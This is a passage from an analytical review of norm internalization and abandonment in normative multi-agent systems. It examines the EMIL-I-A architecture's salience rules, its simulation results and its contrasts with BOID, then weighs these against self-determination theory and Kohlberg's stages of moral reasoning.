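The 2015 rule requires ten identical decisions but does not require them to be decisions to comply, so an agent can internalize a norm it has never followed. Suppose a newcomer joins the file-sharing network after all enforcement has ended. Eight of its ten neighbors still share, because they have internalized the norm, and two refuse. The newcomer sees no risk of punishment, so it refuses every time. Its weighted cues come to −0.99 + 2.64 − 1.32 = 0.33, so salience slowly rises and reaches 1 after 76 rounds. By then the newcomer has refused 76 times in a row, so it meets both conditions and internalizes the norm.

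The designers also write that an agent may come to break a norm automatically. If the rule worked that way here, the newcomer would start refusing automatically just when the norm seemed most important to it. Presumably they meant ten decisions to comply. Their example is a driver who calculates at each red light that stopping is better than risking a fine, and eventually stops without thinking about it.

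The designers accept that these conditions need testing in laboratory experiments. Nothing in the theory explains why the number should be ten.

### Cooperation after punishment ends

Andrighetto and colleagues tested the 2010 version with populations of 100 agents. In each time step, the agents formed random pairs and played a Prisoner's Dilemma. They could then punish opponents who had defected, which cost the punisher 1 unit and the defector 4. The populations contained three kinds of agent in the main runs:

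- *Educators:* Ten agents held a norm of cooperation from the start and sent messages about it.
- *Internalizers:* These agents also knew the norm. Until they internalized it, they defected whenever they thought the risk of punishment was 30% or less.
- *Strategic agents:* These knew nothing about norms and chose whichever action had paid best in the past.

The researchers varied the proportion of internalizers to strategic agents and averaged the results of 25 runs.

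In the most informative test, agents could punish only until step 600. Cooperation remained stable after that in populations with many internalizers, but not in those with few. Strategic agents started defecting once punishment ended, and the internalizers saw these defections go unpunished. The more strategic agents there were, the faster the norm's salience fell. The internalizers then went back to calculating, which gave them no reason to cooperate. Populations with many internalizers had fewer defections, so their agents kept the norm for longer.

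The results were similar when the chance of punishment declined gradually. When it increased gradually, populations with more internalizers punished less often. Since punishing uses resources, this benefits the whole group.

The researchers also ran simulations with "normative" agents, which know the norm and expect punishment but cannot internalize. These agents defected when the perceived risk fell below 30%. They differ from the internalizing agents only in this inability, so it must explain any difference in how long the two types cooperate.

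An individual internalizer keeps cooperating for a while after the risk of punishment disappears, because it no longer considers that risk. Internalizers can sustain the norm for one another if there are many of them, but a few among many strategic agents soon lose it.

The test was also less severe than it sounds. Punishment ended at about step 600, just as the internalizers had finished internalizing the norm. If it had ended at step 300, most of them would presumably still have been calculating, and would have defected. The educators could also keep sending messages after punishment ended, and each message raised salience as much as a sanction did. A run without punishment or messages would better test whether the agents depended on outside support.

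### A comparison with learning agents

The 2015 simulations used a more complicated setting, based on file-sharing networks. Each agent sometimes needs a service that another agent can provide. An agent that shares a service is then busy for some time and cannot look for what it needs. A purely self-interested agent will therefore use others' services and never offer its own, and if every agent does this, no agent gets any services.

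Under one norm, agents should always share when asked, and under the other, they should share only when they have enough capacity to provide high quality. Which norm suits the network better depends on the available capacity and the quality users want, both of which changed during the runs.

EMIL-I-A's designers compared it with agents that use Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. After each choice, such an agent updates its estimate of what the action is worth:

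new estimate = (1 − *r*) × old estimate + *r* × reward

Here *r*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the agent learns. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but a quarter of the time it picks at random.

Each run had 50 agents and lasted 20,000 time steps, and the designers averaged the results of 25 runs for each mix of agents. They increased the number of EMIL-I-A agents from 0 to 50, ten at a time. The percentage of successful transactions, in which a user got a service of the quality it needed, rose in proportion to the number of EMIL-I-A agents.

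This is weak evidence for internalization, because the Q-learning agents were bound to do badly. Sharing reduces their payoff unless they are likely to be punished for refusing. They also never punish, since punishing reduces their payoff and brings no immediate return. EMIL-I-A agents do punish, and the designers made them ignore this loss when deciding whether to punish. Successful transactions would probably increase if agents that share and enforce sharing replaced agents that take without giving, even if none of them internalized anything.

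The EMIL-I-A agents in this experiment also had the advantage of all knowing both norms from the start, with a salience of 0.9, while the Q-learning agents could not represent norms at all. A fairer comparison would use agents with the same knowledge and willingness to punish, but without the ability to internalize. The simpler 2010 experiments included agents of roughly this kind, so they are more convincing on this point.

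The account of the results is also slightly inconsistent. The designers say that the Q-learning agents always ask for services and never share, but an agent that chooses at random a quarter of the time should share occasionally.

The simulations also don't show whether internalization saves effort, one of the two reasons EMIL-I-A is supposed to do it. The designers acknowledge this, though they expect that it does. An agent that has internalized a norm skips the cost-benefit calculation but still updates the norm's salience from six cues at every step. The skipped calculation is fairly simple in these simulations, since it mostly depends on whether the risk of punishment is above a threshold. The savings might be larger for an agent with many options and complicated consequences to consider.

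### Where the norms come from

EMIL-I-A agents do not invent norms. In another experiment, the designers used a network of 50 such agents and varied how many were "norm holders", which knew the two norms from the start. The population never recognized either norm without norm holders, but with five of them, or 10% of the population, the norms spread and other agents began to internalize them.

This is because EMIL-I-A, like EMIL-A, has to hear about a norm before recognizing it. In the version that Villatoro and colleagues used, the agent must receive at least two messages about the norm from consistent agents and observe ten actions that comply with or defend it. But only an agent that has recognized a norm will impose sanctions or send messages about it, so without a norm holder, no agent can send the first message.

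During the first 2,000 steps, the norms were more salient in populations that started with more norm holders. After about step 5,000, when the agents had recognized both norms, the initial number no longer mattered. A small group can therefore start the process, and the agents it persuades continue it by complying, sanctioning and sending messages of their own.

An agent sees only its neighbors, so the norms it internalizes depend on its place in the network. The designers placed 60 agents in a ring, each with six neighbors. In two opposite quarters, services had unlimited capacity and users accepted low quality. In the other two, capacity was limited and users wanted high quality. Agents in different parts of the ring internalized two different norms, which coexisted. The designers present this as a strength, since each norm suited local conditions. The result also shows that an EMIL-I-A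 agent internalizes whatever norm its neighbors practice and defend, which could be a harmful one.

### Does a repeated decision become an end in itself?

EMIL-I-A's designers say that it models the first depth of internalization, in which the agent has a normative goal that does not depend on enforcement. But they also say that the agent complies automatically, without making a decision, which is how they describe the deepest level. In some ways the program fits neither description. At the first depth, an agent enforces the norm on itself through guilt and pride, but EMIL-I-A has no emotions. EMIL-I-A also keeps checking whether the norm is still important, which an agent with a purely automatic response would not need to do.

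The more serious question is whether EMIL-I-A ever acquires a new motive. The driver who stops at red lights to avoid a fine makes the same calculation ten times, gets the same result each time, and then no longer calculates. The way she decides has changed, but she has only stored the answer to a question about fines. Similarly, someone might work out the cheapest route to work and take it every morning without coming to value the route as an end in itself.

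Castelfranchi's account of routines supports the same conclusion. If a routine lets the driver skip deliberation, and the original deliberation still justifies it, then her reason for stopping is still the fine, even though she no longer thinks about it. Castelfranchi also insists that habits and routines alone are not enough for norms to work, because people must recognize norms as norms.

The designers could reply that salience makes the difference. EMIL-I-A internalizes a norm only when it has made ten identical decisions and the norm is as salient as possible. Whether it keeps complying then depends on the norm's standing in the group, not on the agent's own risk of punishment. If the camera disappears but other drivers still stop and disapprove of those who don't, the driver will keep stopping. This is close to having a goal that depends only on the belief that the norm exists, and it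 does set her apart from the commuter.

The reply is good but incomplete. Salience partly reflects enforcement, since punishments and sanctions raise it and unpunished violations lower it. An agent that relies on salience therefore still depends on penalties, but indirectly and with a delay. It also relies on what other agents do, so its compliance resembles conformity at least as much as commitment to the norm.

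Andrighetto and colleagues define a goal as a representation of a state of the world that the agent wants to reach and monitors while it acts. This definition suggests a way to test for a real goal. Suppose the driver's brakes fail as she approaches a red light. If she has only a reflex, she presses the pedal and does nothing more. If her goal is to stop, she notices that the car is still moving and tries the handbrake or a lower gear. In the simulations, the agents either share or refuse, and sharing never goes wrong in a way that they could correct. The results therefore cannot show whether an internalizer has the goal of complying or has merely stopped considering the alternative.

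Another test is what the agent does when it starts to deliberate again. A driver who had come to respect the rule would count it as a reason to stop, even if she thought a fine was unlikely. The designers say that a normative goal gives EMIL-I-A a reason to comply in addition to its self-interest. But when its automatic compliance ends, the agent returns to its earlier calculation and violates the norm if the risk of punishment is below the same threshold as before.

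## Abandonment: how an agent lets go of a norm

When an EMIL-I-A agent stops complying with a norm automatically, it goes back to weighing costs and benefits and may well still decide to comply, so it has not necessarily given up the norm. An agent can let go of a norm in several ways, which are easy to confuse because they can produce the same behavior.

### Four drivers at one red light

Suppose four drivers go through the same red light on the same night.

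- The first is late for a flight. She still has the goal of stopping at red lights, but this time another goal wins. She *breaks* the norm once.
- The second has an ambulance behind her and moves forward to let it pass. She *suspends* the norm because the situation calls for an exception, and it applies again when the ambulance has gone.
- The third used to stop without thinking and now decides at each light. Tonight the road is empty, so she drives on. If she saw a police car, she would stop. Her norm has gone back to case-by-case decision, which is *de-internalization*.
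- The fourth no longer has the goal of stopping, although she knows what the law says. She has *abandoned* the norm.

Watching the drivers for longer would help. At the next light, the first two will probably stop, the third will stop if stopping seems worthwhile, and the fourth will stop only if there is cross traffic.

Researchers do not always distinguish these cases. Andrighetto and colleagues write that when a normative goal in EMIL-A loses out to other goals, the agent eventually abandons it and violates the norm. But the agent still has the normative belief, which can produce a new goal at the next light, so the agent is closer to the first driver than to the fourth.

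A norm can also expire. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) represents the condition that ends a norm as a point in time. If a driver must move her car by noon for a street sweeper, the obligation ends at noon without her deciding to drop it.

Researchers have studied how agents acquire norms far more than how they lose them. *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems* (Hollander and Wu, 2011) argues that forgetting norms matters in systems that are complex or short of resources, but reports finding no specific research on how forgetting affects performance.

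### The dropping rules of 1998

The 1998 theory of norm acceptance has separate rules for dropping normative goals and ordinary goals. An agent drops a normative goal when the norm changes or no longer applies to the agent. It drops an ordinary goal only when it knows it cannot achieve the goal or when something more urgent comes up.

The difference arises because an agent has a reason for a normative goal only while it believes that the norm exists, whereas it has another reason for an ordinary goal, including an internalized norm in the 1998 sense.

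The rule for ordinary goals seems incomplete. The clean-air program should also drop its goal if the workers next door move away, even though it could still achieve low emissions and nothing more urgent has come up.

Even so, under the rules, when an agent drops a norm is a useful clue to how it held that norm. The table compares the license program, the clean-air program and a third program with a general goal of respecting legitimate norms. It shows what each should do when one thing changes and the rest stays the same.

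| Program | The agency stops revoking licenses | The legislature repeals the limit | Other factories ignore the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to keep its license | Drops the goal | Drops the goal | Keeps it |
| Respects norms | Keeps it | Drops the goal | Keeps it |
| Wants clean air | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it, unless their smoke makes clean air impossible |

No single column separates all three programs. An observer who saw only the repeal could not tell whether a program had complied because the limit was law or because breaking it risked the loss of a license. The order of events also matters. If the agency stops enforcing the limit a year before the repeal, the observer can identify the license program during that year because it stops complying while the limit is still law.

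The clue is less reliable for agents with habits. A program that runs an old routine may keep emissions low for months after the repeal without having clean air as a goal. A test like the one with the failing brakes would distinguish it from the clean-air program.

### From a salience of 1 to a salience of 0

EMIL-I-A does not drop an internalized norm when someone repeals it. In the 2015 version, the agent de-internalizes a norm when two conditions hold:

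1. The norm's salience has fallen to 0.
2. Another norm for exactly the same kind of situation has a higher salience.

An agent can internalize a norm only when the norm's salience is 1, but it does not abandon the norm as soon as the salience drops below 1. An internalized norm still controls the agent's behavior at a salience of 0.05. The designers chose these conditions so that agents would not keep switching between two norms of similar salience.

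For example, the agent with ten neighbors in the file-sharing network internalized the norm of sharing in round ten, with a salience of 1. Suppose all enforcement and reminders then stop, and only two neighbors go on sharing. The agent's weighted cues come to 0.99 for its own sharing, 0.66 for the two neighbors who share and −5.28 for the eight who refuse unpunished. The total is −3.63, so salience falls by about 0.07 per round and reaches 0 in round 24. If a rival norm has any salience by then, the agent goes back to calculating, sees no risk of punishment and stops sharing. An agent that had never internalized the norm would have stopped as soon as it noticed that the risk had fallen to 30% or less.

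Internalization therefore prolongs cooperation by 14 rounds here, and by more if the decline is milder. With five neighbors still sharing, salience takes 76 rounds to reach 0, and with six it does not fall.

Andrighetto and colleagues call this resistance to change "a sort of inertia". Some of it comes from the weight of the agent's own sharing, without which the 76 rounds would fall to 31.

The agent's own behavior also makes the loss hard to reverse. Once it starts refusing, it contributes −0.99 to salience per round, and salience cannot rise unless at least eight neighbors share. If six or seven neighbors share and there is no enforcement, an agent that still shares automatically will keep the norm indefinitely, while one that has already dropped it will never recover it.

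Strictly speaking, these conditions describe de-internalization, not abandonment. Neither version of EMIL-I-A has a rule for deleting a norm the agent has already recognized. But once a norm is de-internalized, the agent's only reason to hold the normative goal is fear of punishment. If nobody punishes violations, the agent abandons the norm at once.

### A dead norm with no rival

The second condition creates a problem when no other norm covers the situation. For example, suppose drivers must stop and look where a road crosses a railway line, and one driver has internalized this norm. The railway then closes, and the other drivers no longer stop. The norm's salience falls to 0, but no new norm replaces it, because "drive normally" is not a norm about level crossings. Read literally, the 2015 rule requires her to keep stopping at the unused tracks forever.

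The designers probably did not intend this. Elsewhere they write as if a large fall in salience were enough for an agent to abandon a norm. The 2010 agents had only one norm, cooperation, and they went back to calculating when it lost its salience. The rival condition is useful when two norms compete, but a designer could waive it when there is only one.

Human norms, too, can disappear without being replaced. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the life cycle of norms with smoking in Europe. In the early twentieth century, manufactured cigarettes replaced the dark tobacco that smokers had used in pipes, cigars and hand-rolled cigarettes. But the share of men who smoked in Northern Europe later fell, from 70–90% in 1950 to 30–40% in 1990, and many of these men presumably just stopped. The book uses these figures, which measure behaviour,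 to infer what people found acceptable.

A norm may also fade because the agent has no occasion to apply it. According to Andrighetto and colleagues' 2010 paper, salience can decline if a normative belief stays inactive for some time. The 2015 formula has no term for this, so an agent's estimate of salience stays the same when it observes no compliance, violations, punishments or messages. Under that formula, a driver who spent twenty years on an island without traffic lights would return with her norm of stopping at red lights as strong as when she left. People are probably less constant. According to *How Does Forgetting Erode Norm Adherence?* (2025), earlier research shows that people can adhere to a norm for a long time but that their adherence eventually declines, by mechanisms that are not yet understood.

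### Changing norms when conditions change

The 2015 simulations tested whether agents could exchange one internalized norm for another. In a run called the Complex Loop, the designers changed the conditions three times over 20,000 steps. All 50 agents were of the EMIL-I-A type and knew two sharing norms from the start. Norm 1 was to always share, and norm 2 was to share only at high quality.

| Steps | Clients a provider can serve well | Quality that users need | Norm the agents internalized |
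|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2,000 | Unlimited | High | Norm 1 |
| 2,000–5,000 | 3 | High | Norm 2 |
| 5,000–15,000 | 3 | Low is enough | Norm 1 |
| 15,000–20,000 | 3 | High | Norm 2 |

The designers report that the agents adjusted to each change only after some unsuccessful transactions. In another run, capacity declined gradually after step 2,000, and the agents slowly began to replace norm 1 with norm 2 after step 8,000, when capacity was much smaller.

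In these runs, users' reactions to the service they receive help guide the agents towards a norm that suits the conditions, although no agent works out which norm that is. A user who needs high quality may punish a provider for poor service, while one who is happy with low quality will not. The other agents see these reactions and update their estimates. This is efficient as long as those harmed by a bad norm can object to it. If the harm fell on someone outside the network, the agents would get no signal.

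The two norms also overlap, because a provider that shares a high-quality service complies with both. In a simpler run, where capacity was limited and users wanted high quality throughout, agents that had internalized norm 2 generally did not become a majority. The designers attribute this to the overlap, which kept norm 1 salient, and plan to find a scenario in which neither norm includes the other. The Complex Loop also always had a rival norm available, so it could not test what happens to a dead norm when there is no rival.

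A norm can disappear from one part of a network while remaining common in another. In the ring of 60 agents, two norms coexisted because agents saw only their neighbors' behavior. Similarly, in the smoking data, men in Northern Europe were giving up smoking while it spread among women, reaching nearly half of those in Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands by 1970. An EMIL-I-A agent that moved to a quarter of the ring where the other norm prevailed should therefore replace its norm with the local one, however well the old norm had served it.

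### When exceptions wear out the norm

EMIL-I-A has a separate module for emergencies. Its designers give each type of urgent event a salience value. When such an event occurs, the agent compares this value with the salience of the norm that usually governs the situation, and acts on whichever is higher. They call the preset values a shortcut, since agents should ideally learn what counts as urgent.

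Their example is a scientist who discovers, a day before a deadline, that some simulations need to run again. The scientist asks colleagues for computing time. The colleagues normally serve requests in order of arrival, but they make an exception.

In the simulations, the agents handled emergencies successfully when a request was explicitly marked as urgent. But other agents recorded each exception to the norm as an unpunished violation, so the norm lost salience. When emergencies came too often, agents that had internalized the norm went back to calculating whether to comply. The designers conclude that internalizers can manage emergencies only if they are rare.

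This is a flaw in how the agents interpret what they see. On a street beside a hospital, half the drivers at any red light might have to move forward to let an ambulance pass. They all have a good reason to break the rule. Under the formula, the norm's salience for an onlooker who always stops would still fall from 1 to 0 in 76 rounds, just as if half the drivers had stopped caring about the rule. A human onlooker would hear the sirens and might even think better of the drivers for moving.

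Less urgent events can also override a norm once it has weakened, and each of these exceptions weakens it further. For example, an emergency with a value of 0.7 does not override a norm with a salience of 0.9, but it does once the salience has dropped to 0.6.

A designer could fix much of this by telling agents not to count a violation when they recognize an emergency that justifies it. The agents already have a module for recognizing emergencies, but they use it only for their own decisions. Observers who could not hear the siren would still draw the wrong conclusion, unless the driver could explain herself afterwards.

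### Good norms in bad company

EMIL-I-A abandons a norm mainly because other agents break it and nobody objects. The best argument for this design is that norms become obsolete, and an open system may have no authority to repeal them. If most of the group has stopped following a norm and no longer defends it, an agent that keeps following it may be wasting its effort. Inertia protects the norm against short disruptions, such as a lapse in enforcement.

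But agents break good norms too. When eight of ten neighbors in the file-sharing network refuse to share, the norm of sharing is needed more than before. The internalizer still sees the same cues as the driver at the disused railway, and it drops the norm just as quickly. In the 2010 simulations, small groups of internalizers lost the norm of cooperation in roughly this way.

Changing how fast salience falls does not solve the problem, because a slower decline would help the cooperator but make the driver waste more time, and a faster one would do the reverse. An agent could treat the two cases differently only if it knew what the norm is for and whether it still serves that purpose.

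In the 2010 version, punishments and messages count as evidence only if they involve "consistent" agents, so an agent that violates a norm cannot raise its salience by urging others to follow it. Unpunished defections, however, count whoever commits them, so free riders can still have a large influence on whether the norm is abandoned.

The mechanism can also fail in the opposite direction, by preserving a useless norm. Andrighetto and colleagues note that a population of only internalizers would not be ideal, because internalizers need some strategic or merely calculating agents to break them out of their automatic behavior. If everyone complies without thinking, there are almost no violations to observe, and the norm's salience stays high whether or not it serves a purpose. Agents can therefore detect that a norm is obsolete only if some of them are already willing to break it.

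Hammoud, Tang and Ahmad (2016), in *A model of norms decay by agents' actions*, also study norms that vanish because of what agents do. They point out that a norm can have positive, negative or neutral consequences for a system. A mechanism that responds only to how many agents follow a norm cannot distinguish between these consequences.

Andrighetto and colleagues expect internalized goals to be more persistent in people than this mechanism suggests. They hypothesize that someone who has worked hard to internalize a norm will be more reluctant to give it up than a goal they had from the start, because people dislike losses more than they like equivalent gains. They also expect internalizers to be especially intolerant of violations, since a violation threatens their commitment. The simulations could not test the first hypothesis because EMIL-I-A doesn't record how much effort it put into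 internalizing a norm.

### Dropping a norm because it is wrong

People sometimes give up a norm that everyone around them follows and enforces, because they come to think it is unjust. None of the architectures described so far has a rule for this. Agents built on them drop or override norms because penalties have changed, the norm has lapsed, other agents have stopped complying, or something else matters more in a particular case.

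The 1998 theory comes close in one respect. If the furnace program accepts its emissions limit and later learns that the official who drafted the rule stands to profit, it can stop believing that the limit is a genuine norm, and its normative goal then loses its support. But this is a judgment about where the limit came from. If an honest official with full authority issued a cruel rule, the rule would pass all three of the theory's checks, and an agent that obeyed out of respect for legitimate norms in general would have no basis for rejecting it.

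Some other designs let agents store or challenge norms without giving them a moral reason to drop any. According to Yan and colleagues, agents in the NBDI architecture update their set of adopted norms independently of their beliefs, desires and intentions, then select only desires that comply with that set. Keeping norms in a separate set makes it easy to remove one, but does not by itself give agents a reason to do so.

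Morris-Martin and colleagues propose a framework in which agents can ask for a norm to be changed. An agent may do so on four grounds:

- Complying with the current norms leads to a conflict.
- The agent keeps concluding that violating a norm is the rational choice.
- A new or revised norm could bring about a better outcome for the agent or the system.
- The agent is dissatisfied with the current norms, for example because they forbid an efficient way of reaching its goals.

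The agent sends its request to a specialized "synthesizer" agent, which drafts a norm and defends it before other synthesizers. If enough of them agree, a final decision-maker, which may include a human, accepts or rejects the change. The framework also allows removing a norm that a large share of agents violate.

The second ground, like EMIL-I-A, deals with an agent that repeatedly reaches the same conclusion. An EMIL-I-A agent then stops reconsidering the question, while an agent in this framework can take its conclusion to someone who can change the rule. None of the four grounds is explicitly moral, although the third and fourth are broad enough to cover a moral complaint if an agent could form one.

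*Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) distinguishes "norm-aware" agents from "value aware" agents. Norm-aware agents decide whether to comply by considering their goals, the penalties and the likelihood of enforcement. Value-aware agents can also help create and revise norms by reasoning about which values a norm supports. Such an agent could object that a norm everyone obeys conflicts with fairness or privacy. Of these designs, this one comes closest to judging a norm wrong, but the agent's role is to help revise the group's norm. It is a further question what the agent should do with its own goal of complying while the group disagrees.

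In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) list detecting mismatches between a system's norms and its members' values as an open challenge. They propose reducing these mismatches by both refining the norms and influencing the members' values. If an agent considers a norm wrong, the system may therefore change the norm or try to change the agent's values.

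## Is this internalization as psychologists understand it?

Psychologists and sociologists studied how people internalize norms long before anyone tried to program an agent to do it. In 2010 Martin Neumann, who worked on the European project that produced EMIL-A, used theories from both fields to assess BOID. He concluded that BOID agents do not fully internalize norms.

Neumann thinks realistic behavior alone cannot show whether a simulated agent resembles a person. He points to a well-known model of how neighborhoods become segregated, which has several versions that make different assumptions but that nobody can tell apart by their results. Judging whether a model captures internalization therefore requires examining how its agents work internally. Neumann accepts that engineers may care only whether a design is useful.

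### From Freud to BOID

His argument runs as follows:

1. Internalization separates following a norm from giving in to coercion, so a realistic model of human norms needs it.
2. BOID stores obligations and desires in separate components.
3. This separation treats the individual and society as opponents. The agent starts with private desires, and society adds demands that conflict with them.
4. More recent psychology holds that people can make a social demand their own, after which the opposition disappears.
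5. A BOID agent's obligations never become its own desires, so it cannot internalize them in this full sense.

Neumann finds the same opposition in two older theories. Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, divided a person into an egoistic part, present from birth, and a social part that comes from upbringing. In his view, people have internalized a norm once they no longer feel society's coercion. Sigmund Freud distinguished the id, which seeks immediate pleasure, from the superego, which holds society's moral code and produces guilt and shame. The id resembles desires in BOID, and the superego resembles obligations. In Freud's theory, the ego settles conflicts between the id and the superego, while BOID settles conflicts by a fixed order of priority.

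Step 3 goes too far. Neumann writes that the obligations component has an effect only when it conflicts with the desires, but a BOID agent that is obliged to visit its mother-in-law, and has no other plans or desires, will visit her. Separate components allow for a conflict between the individual and society without requiring one. This objection doesn't affect the conclusion, which depends only on the rule staying among the obligations. Neumann also grants that BOID's designers never set out to model internalization.

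### Four grades of motivation

The recent psychology in step 4 is mainly self-determination theory, a theory of motivation that Deci and Ryan (2000) set out. People are intrinsically motivated when they do something because it interests them, and extrinsically motivated when they do it for the sake of some result. Few people stop at red lights out of interest. But extrinsic motives differ in how far a person has internalized them:

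| Grade | What sustains the behavior | A driver at a red light |
|---|---|---|
| External regulation | Rewards and penalties from others | She stops because of the camera |
| Introjection | Her own pride, guilt or shame | She would be ashamed to drive through |
| Identification | She accepts the value of the behavior | She agrees that stopping protects pedestrians |
| Integration | That value also fits with her other values and her identity | Stopping is part of being the considerate person she wants to be |

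These grades of internalization can be hard to tell apart from the outside. In a study of schoolchildren that Deci and Ryan review, introjected and identified motives both correlated with trying hard at school. But introjected motives also correlated with anxiety and coping poorly with failure, while identified motives correlated with enjoying school.

In a 1994 experiment, Deci and three colleagues combined behavioral evidence with self-reports. They gave participants a boring task and varied whether they explained why it mattered, acknowledged that it was dull, and emphasized choice over control. They then left the participants free to continue or do something else.

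Each of the three measures made people continue more. When the researchers used two or three of them, the people who continued most also tended to value the task and feel free while doing it. When they used one or none, the people who continued most felt less free and enjoyed the task less. Deci and Ryan interpret the first pattern as integration and the second as introjection. The results fit that reading, although valuing a task and feeling free would also fit identification.

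### Where the designs fall on this scale

Neumann places BOID's obligations at introjection. The rule is inside the agent, which may follow it without any threat, but it remains separate from what the agent wants. This matches the structure of introjection but not its motive. *Testing self-supportive strategies to regulate autonomy and motivation* (2024) describes introjected behavior as the result of internal pressures, such as concerns about guilt or self-worth. A BOID agent has no such concerns and follows an obligation because its designer ranked obligations high enough.

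EMIL-I-A's designers mention guilt and pride when describing their first depth of internalization. By Deci and Ryan's definitions, an agent that complies because of these feelings has only introjected the norm.

The automatic response, which the designers treat as the deepest level of internalization, fits the psychologists' account even less well. *Fear and the internalization of external regulation* (2026), a study of mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic, puts automatic habits at the most basic level of internal regulation, because people carry them out without thinking about what the behavior achieves. A driver who brakes automatically has therefore internalized the norm most deeply on the designers' scale but least deeply on the study's.

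The theories also disagree about whether compliance has to be an end in itself, as EMIL-I-A's designers require. For Deci and Ryan, even an integrated motive is extrinsic, because the person acts for something beyond the activity. The clean-air program from the 1998 theory, which kept emissions low to keep the air next door clean, may therefore be closer to identification than EMIL-I-A is. It acts on the value of what the norm prescribes, although it has no wider identity that this value could be part of.

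### Two ideas of autonomy

Broersen and colleagues include obligations in their design partly because agents can violate them, and they cite Dignum's argument that agents can do so because they are autonomous. Neumann points out that self-determination theory uses the word "autonomy" quite differently. Deci and Ryan define it as volition, or acting in harmony with one's integrated sense of self, and warn against confusing it with independence or individualism.

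By their definition, a driver who stops only because she would be ashamed not to is less autonomous than one who stops because she cares about pedestrians, even though both obey the same rule. A selfish BOID agent that breaks its obligations whenever they conflict with its desires is clearly autonomous in Dignum's sense, but BOID cannot represent whether the agent acts on values it has made its own.

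Neumann takes the contrast further and says that software designers count agents as autonomous only if norms are not among their desires. This overstates the conflict. A BOID agent can fail to act on a desire as well as on an obligation, so it could violate a norm that had become one of its desires. Similarly, the driver who cares about pedestrians can still run a red light to get a bleeding passenger to the hospital. An agent could be autonomous in both senses, since one concerns what it can do and the other concerns how it relates to its reasons.

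### Moving a rule into the desires

Neumann's remedy is to connect the two components. Once a norm is salient enough, its rule should move from the obligations to the desires. A small example shows what this would do. An agent observes that dinner is over and that there is a film on television. Its rules are:

- *Belief:* If I watch the film, I do not wash up.
- *Belief:* If I wash up, I do not watch the film.
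- *Obligation:* If dinner is over, I wash up.
- *Desire:* If there is a film on, I watch it.

A selfish agent applies its desire before its obligation and concludes that it will watch the film. It then concludes from its beliefs that it will not wash up, so the obligation can no longer apply.

If the agent internalizes the norm, the rule about washing up becomes a desire, and the agent then has two conflicting desires. In the simplest version of BOID, every rule has its own priority number, so the designer must decide which desire comes first. The table shows the results for a selfish agent and for a social one, which puts obligations before desires.

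| Agent | Washing up is an obligation | It is a desire ranked above the film | It is a desire ranked below the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Watches the film | Washes up | Watches the film |
| Social | Washes up | Washes up | Watches the film |

Moving the rule from the obligations to the desires makes a difference to the selfish agent here only if the designer also ranks it high among the desires. For the social agent, the move can only weaken the norm, because washing up came before every desire when it was an obligation and now has to compete with them. A social agent that internalizes the norm may therefore start leaving the dishes unwashed, whereas Deci and Ryan expect people to keep up a behavior better once they have accepted its value.

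Turning an obligation into a desire can also make a selfish agent behave worse. Suppose there is no film, but a neighbor is calling for help. The agent's obligation to help ranks above its obligation to wash up, and it believes it cannot do both. If both rules are obligations, it goes to help. If only the rule about washing up has become a desire, the agent applies that rule first and washes up instead. A selfish agent puts any norm it has internalized, however trivial, before every obligation it has not internalized.

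A designer could prevent this by ranking the rules individually, regardless of component. But then the ranking would determine what the agent does, and moving the rule to another component would only change its label.

Neumann calls his proposal a broad framework and does not specify what should drive the transfer. The proposal also does not achieve integration, which requires a person to reconcile a norm with her other values. In the example, the desire to wash up still conflicts with the desire to watch the film, and nothing in the agent reconciles them.

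If an agent moved all its obligations into its desires, it would have only beliefs, desires and intentions left. Neumann accepts this, and suggests that BDI agents may count as moral agents while BOID agents are merely normative ones. But a designer could build a BDI agent with a desire to wash up from the start. The two agents would have the same rules and behave the same way, although only the first would have internalized anything.

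### Counting cues and judging reasons

In EMIL-I-A, an agent internalizes a norm only when the norm's salience reaches the maximum. BOID has no such trigger. Neumann was not writing about EMIL-I-A, but he warns that in people the salience of a norm is not the same as statistical frequency. People make a moral rule part of their identity through judgment, an ability they develop over many years.

His main evidence is the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who followed people's moral reasoning as they grew up. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man's wife will die without a medicine that he cannot afford, and the pharmacist refuses to give it to him. Should he steal it? Kohlberg was interested in the reasons people gave more than in whether they answered yes or no. He sorted these reasons into three levels, each with two stages:

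- *Pre-conventional:* Young children appeal to authority and punishment, then to fair exchange. For example, the man should not steal because he would go to prison.
- *Conventional:* Adolescents and most adults appeal to being a kind person, then to their duties as members of society.
- *Post-conventional:* A minority of adults appeal to the basic values behind a society's laws, then to universal principles. For example, the man may steal because a life matters more than property.

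Neumann points out that a norm's content changes as a person internalizes it. Someone who reaches the last level has formed a more abstract principle than the rule against stealing, rather than simply moving that rule from one mental list to another. She can use that principle to decide when to break the rule.

EMIL-I-A does nothing like this. It adds up compliance, violations, punishments and messages, and a message raises salience by the same amount whatever reason it gives. "Share, because otherwise we will all be worse off" has the same effect as "share, or else". An EMIL-I-A agent that internalized a norm against stealing would have no principle by which to decide whether to steal the medicine. Its emergency module could make an exception only if the designer had given that emergency a high enough value.

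Andrighetto and colleagues wrote in 2010, in setting out the theory behind EMIL-I-A, that salience also depends on how closely a norm is tied to the agent's own beliefs, goals and values, but the program's formula for salience includes none of these. The reasons people give Kohlberg's interviewers may not be what moves them to act, in which case judgment may matter less to internalization than Neumann thinks.

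A further problem is that an EMIL-I-A agent gathers its evidence only from its neighbors in the network. According to Neumann, people take on norms from the groups they belong to, but also from reference groups, whose values they share without being members. For example, someone may follow the norms of a political movement that none of her neighbors support. Neumann thinks designers could add reference groups without much effort.

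### Does enforcement help or hinder internalization?

Suppose a driver has stopped at the same traffic camera every day for ten years. In EMIL-I-A, the threat of a fine produces the repeated decisions that lead to internalization, and every sanction she sees makes the norm more salient. But according to self-determination theory, behavior that depends on rewards and penalties tends to stop when those incentives are removed, and too much outside pressure hinders internalization.

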